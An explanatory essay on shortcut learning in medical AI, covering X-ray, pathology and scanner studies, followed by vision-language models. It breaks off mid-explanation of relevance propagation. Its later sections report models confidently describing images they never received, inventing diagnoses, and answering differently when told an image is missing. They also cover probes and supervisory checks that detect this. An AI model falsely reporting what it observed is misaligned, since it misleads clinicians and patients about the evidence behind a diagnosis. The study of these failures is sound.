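Geirhos and colleagues' example of a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained networks on several selections of these X-rays and tested each network on X-rays from institutions outside its training data.

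A small calculation shows how much a model can gain by recognising the hospital. Suppose that hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 films, and that 300 patients at A and 20 at B have pneumonia. A model that recognises the hospital and nothing else gives every film from A a high score and every film from B a low one. Medical researchers usually rate such a model by its **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a share s of the sick patients and a share h of the healthy ones come from A, the model's AUC is

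1/2 + (s − h)/2.

Here s is 300/320, or about 0.94, and h is 700/1,680, or about 0.42, so the AUC is 0.76. But within either hospital every film gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. A doctor at A therefore learns nothing from the model about any patient, although many people would consider a detector with an AUC of 0.76 moderately useful.

### COVID-19 and the letter on the film

In many 2020 datasets for detecting COVID-19, all the positive films came from one source and all the negative ones from another. This made s equal to 1 and h equal to 0 in the formula, so a model could reach an AUC of 1 by recognizing the source, without using the lungs.

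DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind to see what a model would learn from it. They took COVID-positive chest X-rays from a GitHub collection of 408 images from 262 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative ones from the NIH's collection of 112,120. They then trained a DenseNet-121 network on these X-rays, following the published COVID-19 detectors. The model did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

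According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers eventually audited hundreds of models to account for chance differences between training runs. Their department, the Allen School (2021), announced the paper's final version when it appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the film, arrows that only the GitHub images had, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The style of these letters differed between the two sources. To test whether the markers affected the model's answer, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between one positive and one negative film. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative film, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for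 the positive film, dividing the odds by about 280.

Pasting anything into a film might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score more than the marker did. These figures come from one pair of films, so they show that a marker can decide a case, but not how often.

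DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop in performance on Spanish films. One was network size, since Sagawa and colleagues had found large networks more prone to shortcuts than small ones in some settings. But performance dropped as much for AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and for a logistic regression on features from a network trained only on ImageNet. The task might also have changed, because films in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

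They then trained models on the Spanish films and tested them on the first dataset. They expected fewer shortcuts because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both. The models again did well on the internal test and badly on the external one. The two Spanish collections still differed, since the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the films dated from different periods.

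Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found much the same in a harder task, telling COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They cropped each film to the area around the lungs, which removes most markers and writing but clearly did not remove every sign of the source. A network trained on German COVID-19 films and NIH pneumonia films had an AUC of 1.00 on new films from those sources and 0.38 on films from elsewhere. An AUC below 0.5 means the network tended to rank the two diseases the wrong way round. That could happen if a feature typical of the German films was more common among the new pneumonia films than among the new COVID-19 ones.

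They also noticed that many earlier studies had compared COVID-19 patients, whose average age was over 40, with pneumonia patients aged one to five. A network trained on such data could tell the two groups apart by the size of the ribcage.

### Signs of what the doctor already thinks

Other cues reflect a judgement that medical staff have already made. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) collects several early examples. One model was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because lesions photographed with a ruler were more often cancerous. Winkler and colleagues (2019) reported that surgical ink on the skin raised another network's melanoma scores and led to more false alarms. In a study by Badgeley and colleagues (2019), the make of the scanner and a note that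 the scan was "urgent" both helped a model to find hip fractures. A pneumonia model had learned to associate portable X-ray machines with the disease.

These links arise because dermatologists measure and mark the lesions that worry them, and staff bring a portable machine to patients too ill to go to the X-ray department. The output of a model that uses such a cue partly reflects the staff's suspicion. If the suspicion is mistaken, the output will look like independent confirmation of it. If nobody has examined the patient yet, as when someone photographs a mole at home, the cue is missing and the output may be falsely reassuring. The kidney-injury models that D'Amour and colleagues studied had access to a similar cue in the timing of blood tests.

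Treatment can leave an even clearer sign. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out trapped air and is easy to see on an X-ray. As a result, a model for detecting collapsed lungs did worst on patients who had not yet received a drain, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020.

Suppose, as an extreme case with made-up numbers, that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and that a model reports a collapse whenever it detects one. The model finds 80% of the cases, but doctors have already treated all of those patients, and it misses all 20 who still need help. It may also raise a false alarm about a patient whose lung has expanded again but whose drain is still in place. The cue is useless here even if it is equally common at every hospital, because doctors insert the drain only after they have diagnosed the collapse.

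### Tumour slides

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of a tumour under a microscope. They can assign the tumour a grade based on how abnormal its cells look, but they usually need a separate molecular test to find out whether it has a particular mutation. Such molecular features are called biomarkers, and doctors use them to choose a treatment. These tests take time and money, so many groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers directly from images of the slices.

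In a paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood and colleagues examined leading models of this kind using more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026). The models' overall accuracy was often high, but it fell substantially when the researchers looked only at patients who were alike in some other respect, such as those with high-grade breast cancer.

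One of the university's examples concerns mutations in the gene BRAF. These often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which faulty DNA repair changes the length of short repeated stretches of DNA. A network can learn to recognise tumours with MSI and predict a BRAF mutation for all of them.

The formula for the two hospitals also applies here. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that BRAF is mutated in 100 of these and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI gives a high score to 100 of the 140 tumours with the BRAF mutation and to 100 of the 860 without the mutation. Its AUC for BRAF is therefore 1/2 + (0.71 − 0.12)/2, or about 0.80, but only 0.5 within either the MSI or the non-MSI group.

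A drop within subgroups doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Tumours of the same grade resemble each other more than tumours in general, so even a model that detected the mutation's own effects might separate them less accurately. Comparing the networks with a prediction based on tumour grade alone is more informative. On certain tasks, the networks' accuracy scores were just over 80%, while the grade alone scored around 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so on those tasks the network would give a hospital about five percentage points of extra accuracy.

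*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, interprets the field more favourably and concludes that networks can extract molecular information from routine slides. That is compatible with the Warwick result, because a slide that shows MSI does carry information about BRAF. High scores across 110 studies would not show whether the networks had found a mutation's own effects or those of something that accompanies it.

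Slides also carry traces of how they were prepared and scanned. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists differences in staining, scanner optics, image compression and slice thickness among the reasons models do worse on slides from elsewhere. These traces resemble the style of an X-ray marker, whereas the link between BRAF and MSI comes from the disease itself.

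### Two scanners of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether using identical equipment everywhere avoids technical cues. They used photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique in which a laser sends short pulses of light into the tissue, the tissue absorbs the light and gives off sound waves, and the scanner turns these into an image. Blood absorbs light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the technique may help to diagnose poor circulation.

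The researchers used images of the calves of 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from one hospital and two scanners of the same commercial model. One scanner had several broken sensors, and in the other, every eighth sensor registered its signal slightly too early. Both faults left streaks in the images.

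Bender and colleagues corrected these faults, along with several other differences, until the images from the two scanners looked much more alike. A network could still tell which scanner had taken an image with an AUC of 1.0. They then gave networks only a patch measuring 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. The networks identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.98 when the patch included all the wavelengths of light and 0.74 when it included only one. Networks were much worse at recognising the disease, with an AUC of about 0.77 on whole images.

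A recognisable scanner is a problem only if it also predicts the disease. To study this, the researchers selected people for the training set so that scanner and disease were correlated to a chosen degree. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when scanner and disease are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. If half the people in a study are ill and half are scanned on each scanner, a value of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the people on one scanner are ill and 25% on the other.

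At that strength, networks trained to detect the disease leaned towards "ill" for one scanner and "healthy" for the other. The share of healthy people they classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the scanners (95% confidence interval 19 to 75), and the share of patients by 31 points (0 to 62). When scanner and disease were unrelated in the training data, the differences were 7 and 13 points, which could be due to chance. The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, where about 62% of the people scanned on one scanner were ill, compared with 38% on the other.

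The two scanners were different versions of the same model, so part of the difference between their images may come from the design. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with two scanners of the same version. They also created the correlations themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such correlations are in practice. But a split of 62% and 38% could easily arise if one hospital in a joint study treated more severe cases, or by chance in a small study.

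Images from a single scanner may also change over time. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out and manufacturers update their software. If a team scans all its patients in spring and its healthy volunteers in autumn, a network could learn to tell the two groups apart by changes in the scanner rather than by signs of disease.

### Were the COVID-19 data unusually bad?

Researchers assembled the first COVID-19 image collections in a hurry, from whatever X-ray films they could find. One could reasonably object that the failures reflect problems with those collections and are weak evidence about medical models in general.

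*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for this objection. The researchers trained one network on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in the United States. The Henry Ford positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months of 2020, and staff had labelled both by laboratory test. The researchers then tested both networks on three other datasets. Their results are in the last two rows of the table. The first two rows are from Ben Ahmed and colleagues, whose task was slightly different.

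| Training films | Relation between positives and negatives | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and NIH | Different countries | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia | Same region, separate collections | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| COVIDx | Differ in sharpness and contrast | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford | Same hospitals and months | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The Henry Ford network scored lowest of the four on its internal test and highest on external tests, so a perfect internal score was a bad sign here. Ben Ahmed and colleagues are also suspicious of their own score of 1.00, because they think it unlikely that anyone could perfectly separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia by the lungs alone.

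Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the datasets contained two other cues, sharpness and contrast. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, changed the sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the changed films from the rest. They trained other networks the same way on contrast. None of these networks had been trained on films with a COVID-19 label, so they could separate positive from negative films only if the two classes differed in sharpness or contrast. On COVIDx, their AUCs were 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On the three external datasets, which medical professionals had put together, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing.

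One of those three datasets came from Valencia, from the same project as the positive films that DeGrave and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues also took negatives from that project. The Spanish positives therefore seem to have been sound enough, and the problem came from pairing them with negatives from a separate collection.

The objection is right about the size of the collapse. A fall in AUC from 1.00 to about 0.6 comes from data in which the source reveals the answer, and careful collection can prevent it. But some correlation between a disease and the hospital, machine or treatment is normal even in carefully collected medical records, because hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, staff choose machines according to the patient's condition, and treatment follows diagnosis. Bender and colleagues found a bias with one hospital, one model of scanner and a fairly modest correlation.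 Careful collection alone wouldn't have removed the link between BRAF and MSI either.

### Passing an external test for the wrong reason

External tests exposed most of the COVID-19 failures, but researchers ran them too rarely. Kelly and colleagues cite a review that found only 6% of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging models included one. Even an external test reveals a shortcut only if the cue stops working at the new hospital, and DeGrave and colleagues found that some cues still work there.

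Their clearest example is the position of the patient's shoulders, which radiologists don't use to diagnose COVID-19. The shoulders tended to appear at the very top of the image in the GitHub films of COVID-19 patients, and slightly lower in the NIH films. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative film to the top corners, the model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect. The Spanish positives and negatives differed in the same way, so a model that relied on the shoulders would have kept some of its accuracy in the external test.

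DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Radiographers prefer to send the beam from back to front, but often have to send it from front to back if the patient is too ill to stand. The networks recognised both features well on external films too. If men are more likely than women to test positive at every hospital, or if the sickest patients at every hospital have front-to-back films, a COVID-19 model could use these features anywhere.

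The accuracy this would give depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose that, at every hospital, 70% of the COVID-19 patients and 30% of the others have a front-to-back film. By the earlier formula, a model that recognises only the direction of the beam would have an AUC of 1/2 + (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.70 on the internal test and every external one. It would give the same score to every patient with a front-to-back film, infected or not. The Henry Ford network's steady results of 0.75 to 0.79 are good evidence that it doesn't depend on the style of one hospital, but they don't rule out a cue of this kind.

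DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared at new hospitals and shortcuts account for some of the rest. This is plausible but inexact. They showed that a model could use sex and the direction of the beam, but they didn't measure how much their own models relied on either. Part of the lost half may also have come from real signs of disease that look different on other machines. Their models had learned something about lungs, since the attribution maps sometimes highlighted them.

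Ben Ahmed and colleagues offer further evidence that shortcuts can carry over, but it is weak. They tested two networks on films from Arkansas, which neither had been trained on. The network trained on Spanish COVID-19 films was right in 88% of cases, and the one trained on German films in 68%. They suggest that the Spanish and Arkansas films may share a confounder. But every patient in the Arkansas collection had COVID-19, so a network that labelled films as COVID-19 more readily would also have scored higher.

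The tumour slides may be the most important example of a cue that still works at other hospitals. BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur together because of how these cancers develop, so a network that detects only MSI to predict BRAF mutations could do well on slides from many hospitals. It would fail for patients who have one without the other. A doctor who already knows the MSI result most needs a separate answer about BRAF for these same patients.

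A test set that separates such a cue from the disease would expose a network's reliance on it. Bender and colleagues made such sets from their own patients by varying the correlation between scanner and disease from −1 to 1. The network trained on correlated data did well when the correlation in the test data was the same or stronger, but its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. The network trained on uncorrelated data did about equally well on all the test sets. They needed no images from another hospital for this test, but they needed a record of which scanner took each image.

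## Do current vision-language models do this too?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can show it an X-ray, ask what is wrong, and get back a diagnosis with an explanation. The networks in the previous section received only an image, so any shortcut they found had to be in the image. A vision-language model may also find shortcuts in the text it receives, which includes the question and often the patient's history and a list of possible answers.

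Researchers had already found this problem in text-only models. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the answer was usually yes when the second sentence reused the words of the first. The researchers wrote pairs for which that rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models, including BERT, did well on the standard test but wrongly answered yes to the great majority of these pairs.

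### Questions without their images

*Nature Medicine* has published stress tests that the cardiologist Eric Topol and his colleagues ran on leading models (Topol, 2026). In the simplest test, described in the team's 2025 preprint, they removed the images from illustrated questions in two medical journals. GPT-5 correctly answered 80.9% of 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the images and 67.6% without them. On 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, the drop was even smaller, from 86.6% to 82.9%.

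The image therefore changed the outcome in at least 99 of the 743 questions, and it may have mattered in many more. A doctor who reads both the case history and the scan often reaches the diagnosis that the history alone suggested, so removing the scan would not change her answer. This test measures what a model can do without the image, which is an imperfect guide to how it answers with the image.

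Clinicians who rated the collections judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text alone. The team therefore selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal* whose answers depend on the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%, or about 35 correct answers. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7%, or 66 correct answers, without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were almost identical.

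GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to choose an answer. It therefore ranks far below GPT-5 on accuracy in this test, although declining is the right response when the picture is missing.

### Changing the options and swapping the picture

To find out which clues the text contained, the researchers changed the answer options. When they shuffled the order, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, and its score with images rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. These are changes of ten and eight questions, and o4-mini's score without images did not change, so the order of the options explains little.

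Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. The table shows how often GPT-5 answered the same 175 questions correctly as the researchers replaced more of the wrong options.

| Wrong options replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without images, GPT-5 scored above chance with the original answer options, but not once all four wrong options were replaced, so its advantage must have depended on the original set. GPT-5 may have memorized these published questions during training, or it may have learned patterns in how examiners choose wrong answers.

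The right-hand column shows that GPT-5 does use the images, since it could hardly have reached 91% without them. The researchers suggest that the image matters more as the textual cues weaken. A simpler explanation is that the new options were easier to rule out from the image, because they may not look as similar to the right answer as the wrong answers an examiner would choose.

In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "unknown", which would have been a fair answer without an image. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%, as expected if it mostly ruled out "unknown" and chose among the other four options.

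In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the image with one that fitted a previously wrong option and left the question and options unchanged. A model that uses the picture should now choose that option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The picture and the rest of the question now support different answers, much as the tag and the car do when a copyright tag is pasted onto a picture of a car.

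Still, we can't conclude that GPT-5 ignores the picture half the time. The unchanged text may describe symptoms of the original disease, and a doctor might also rely on the history if the scan contradicted it. Some of the new pictures may also have been harder to read. But the drop is large, and it occurs where a scan is most useful, in patients whose scan shows something their history did not suggest.

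Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026) state a similar conclusion in the title of their paper, *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, published in *Nature Communications* the same month.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested whether models indicate when they are working out an answer from the text alone. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without any image. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They counted a response as a **mirage** if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing.

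All the models the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. When they added the kind of instructions people commonly use to test such models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The mirages included descriptions of number plates, expiry dates and brain nodules.

The researchers distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds a false detail to something real, such as an extra object in a photograph. In a mirage, the model describes an image it was never given, and the description may even lead to the right answer.

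They then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any, including a chest X-ray, a skin photograph and an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases were more common in total, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose skin photograph failed to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis, and the reply would not show that the model had no photograph.

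*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports a lower rate from a Carnegie Mellon University study. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases in which the supporting images were missing, using assumptions based on the patient's demographic group. The two rates count different things, because a reply can describe an imaginary X-ray in detail without diagnosing a disease. The 18% is perhaps more worrying, since a patient would act on a diagnosis.

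### How much of a benchmark score comes from the text?

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six widely used benchmarks with the images or videos withheld. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage-score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

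These percentages overstate the problem because they aren't corrected for lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 70% with the images could score 50% without them by guessing at random, which would give it a mirage-score of 50/70, or 71%.

Another part of the paper gives enough detail to calculate some of the accuracies directly. The first two columns of figures in the table are percentages of all the questions. The last column covers only a "cleaned" set, which excludes every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without its image.

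| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Cleaned set, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
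| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Without images, GPT-5.1 kept 63% to 71% of its accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55%. The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. That doesn't match Gemini 3 Pro's results on MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them, or on MedXpertQA, where the gain was also larger. These results may come from a separate run. Either way, Gemini 3 Pro, the newer of the two Gemini models, depended on the images more than the headline average suggests.

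The cleaning removed about three-quarters of the questions from each benchmark, but some of those removals could also be due to luck. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA questions have five options, so three models guessing randomly and independently would all get a question wrong with probability 0.8³, or 51%. The procedure would therefore remove about 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues.

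The scores on the cleaned sets are hard to interpret for a related reason. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone, so a larger share of the remaining questions have misleading wording or a mistake in the answer key. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures. They recommend using them to compare the models that took part in the cleaning, whose ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

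The researchers' strongest evidence against a benchmark comes from a model they trained on ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four American health systems. They trained a text-only Qwen 2.5 language model with 3 billion weights on the public training questions, without the X-rays. On ReXVQA's private test questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model that they compared it with, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

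The model cannot have used the X-rays. The base model was released a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. It must have learned regularities in the questions and options. Asadi and colleagues suspect that some of these regularities come from using language models to help write the questions. For example, if the right option comes from a real radiology report and a language model generates the wrong ones, the two may differ in style.

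But the comparison was also unequal, because the small model had trained on more than half a million questions of the same kind and the radiologists had not. Its result is an internal test score in the sense used earlier, and a hospital's own questions would probably not follow the same patterns. The experiment shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without reading X-rays, but not that the larger models got their scores that way.

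### Sound inference or a false report?

These studies combine two faults that need different remedies. One is in the benchmark. If it is meant to measure how well models read images, it shouldn't include questions that can be answered from the text alone. A model that answers such a question from the text has done nothing wrong. For example, if a case describes a child with a fever, a cough and white spots inside the cheeks, and asks what the photograph of the rash shows, a doctor who couldn't open the photograph would still say measles, with good reason.

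The other fault occurs in the model when it reports seeing something it could not have seen. If the doctor wrote in the child's notes that she had examined the photograph and found a typical rash, the entry would be false even if the child had measles. A colleague would count the history and the photograph as two pieces of evidence when there was only one.

GPT-5's score of 82.9% on *JAMA* questions without their images is mainly evidence about the questions, but confidently describing a missing X-ray is a fault in the model, however good the question is. Asadi and colleagues similarly argue that a model should ask for the missing image instead of answering. They state that they are not claiming models never use images.

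A shortcut, as earlier sections use the term, lies somewhere between the two. A model that receives both a history and a scan can legitimately use the history, but it becomes a problem when the history outweighs a scan that clearly shows something else. Removing the image can't reveal this problem, because nothing is left to conflict with the history. Swapping the image comes closer to revealing it, and the results suggest that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fairly often let the history outweigh the scan.

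### Are the results out of date?

One objection to these studies is that all the models they tested now have successors. The physician Vinay Prasad raises this objection to medical AI research in general. He calls a different paper from June 2026, based on tests from autumn 2025 and February 2026, obsolete on publication and blames the slowness of academic medicine.

He is right that GPT-5's 37.7% can't be taken as the rate for current models. But that doesn't mean the behaviour has gone away, because newer models have not always done better. GPT-4o mostly declined to answer the 175 questions without their images, while the newer GPT-5 answered and was often wrong. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model can have a higher mirage rate than older ones.

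A more recent test covers models from 2026, though it supplies the images. RadLE 2.0 is a set of 200 radiology cases from Ashoka University in India. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

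This scoring removes the advantage that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4o by guessing. A model that is right in 60% of the cases and always fully confident gains 1,200 points and loses 800, ending with 400. If it could recognise the cases it was going to get wrong and say "I don't know" to those, it would score 1,200. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much higher by saying "I don't know" more often.

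Current models differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, nearly equal to the radiologists', but it didn't lead on the main score. Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising when to hand a case to a human, and Meta had recently cut its rate of invented answers by nearly half. Grok 4.5 invented more answers than its predecessor. A developer can evidently train a model to hold back, but general progress doesn't guarantee that it will. RadLE 2.0 cannot show whether any of these models would notice a missing image.

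Better models will not fix the flaw in the benchmarks. If the wording of a question gives away its answer, a model with more medical knowledge will find the clue more easily. Published questions also tend to end up in later models' training data, so Asadi and colleagues recommend benchmarks that stay private or change regularly.

### Why written reasoning doesn't settle it

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not show a doctor what the answer was based on. A model might write, "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe, which suggests pneumonia," because it detected the opacity in the image and inferred pneumonia from it. It might also write the same sentence because it settled on pneumonia when the question mentioned fever and a cough, and then produced a finding that fits that diagnosis.

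Mirages show that the second route is possible. When there is no image, the opacity a model describes cannot have caused its answer, yet Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between descriptions written with and without images. Their small text-only model also learned to write explanations of X-rays by training on similar explanations, and they couldn't tell some of its explanations from the benchmark's reference explanations.

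The stress tests in *Nature Medicine* suggest a similar problem in models that did have the images. The researchers checked the written reasoning by hand and found correct answers justified by features that weren't in the picture. If a model misread the image at the start, its later steps often reinforced the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on both VQA-RAD and the *New England Journal* questions for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points.

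Written reasoning is still somewhat useful because a reader can check whether the opacity it describes is there. If the opacity is absent, the explanation is wrong. Finding it confirms that the description is true, but not that the model used the opacity to reach its answer.

A model's answers also depend on whether it has been told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions twice without images, once unchanged and once with a note that the image was missing and an instruction to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the note in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

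The researchers infer that the model has two ways of working, a cautious one for open guessing and another that exploits hidden patterns while behaving as though an image were present. Memorization is another possible explanation. Without the note, a prompt is closer to the published question, which may have been in the model's training data, and the researchers found that merely naming the benchmark raised accuracy considerably. They acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. Benchmark designers often find questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess, and the result implies that this method will miss some of them.

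Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the difference inside the models instead. They used two models with public weights, one with 2 billion weights and one with 32 billion. For each question about an image, they had another model write four rewordings, and they collected responses to every version with and without the image. They labelled a with-image response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said that it was uncertain or couldn't answer. Some questions produced both kinds of response depending on the wording, which gave matched pairs of responses about the same image.

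The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activity, with the image present in all cases. On the matched pairs, a simple probe that used the activity passed from layer to layer for one response at a time was right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark (guessing would give 50%). A probe that used the difference in activity between the two responses in a pair was right 71% to 97% of the time. A classifier trained on the wording of the responses did consistently worse than the probes that compared matched responses. So the internal activity carried information about the label that the written answer did not show as clearly.

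It is less certain that the probes detect whether a model used the image. The label depends on what the model does when the image is missing, so a model that reads an X-ray properly can count as mirage-like if it would have guessed the same answer without it. Since the paired questions differ in wording, a probe might also pick up which wordings make the model respond that it can't see an image. The researchers therefore call the label a proxy. In a clinic, there would usually be one response to judge and no labelled partner to compare it with. The probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

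The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain little to guess from. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers only from clues in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. If they are right, removing the clues from training questions would reduce only the first kind. They have not yet tested this hypothesis by changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes.

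Asadi and colleagues describe a check that needs no access to a model's internals. A supervising program queries the model again with the question reworded, with altered inputs and without the image, then compares the answers. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the image, that is a reason to distrust it. In a companion study on models that interpret heart images, they report that this check reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy. The individual models still produced mirages, and the system has to run several queries for each answer.

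## How can one find out what a model relied on?

Repeating a question without its image shows whether a model needs the image, but not which part of the image it uses. To find that out, a developer can calculate how much each part contributed to the answer, or edit the picture and see whether the answer changes. Comparing several models or examining the training data also helps in some cases. Some of these methods can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, while others can only test a cue that somebody has already suggested.

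### Dividing the score among the pixels

The map that exposed the copyright tag on the horse pictures came from **layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP). At each layer on the way back from the output, a unit divides the share it has received among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Let aⱼ be the activity of unit j, wⱼₖ the weight from j to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ the share that k has received. Unit j then receives from k

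(aⱼ · wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ · wᵢₖ) · Rₖ.

Consider a made-up horse detector with three inputs, a tag, the outline of a horse and some grass, each with the value 1. It computes

A = ReLU(3·tag + outline) = 4, B = ReLU(2·outline − grass) = 1, score = 2A + 2B = 10.

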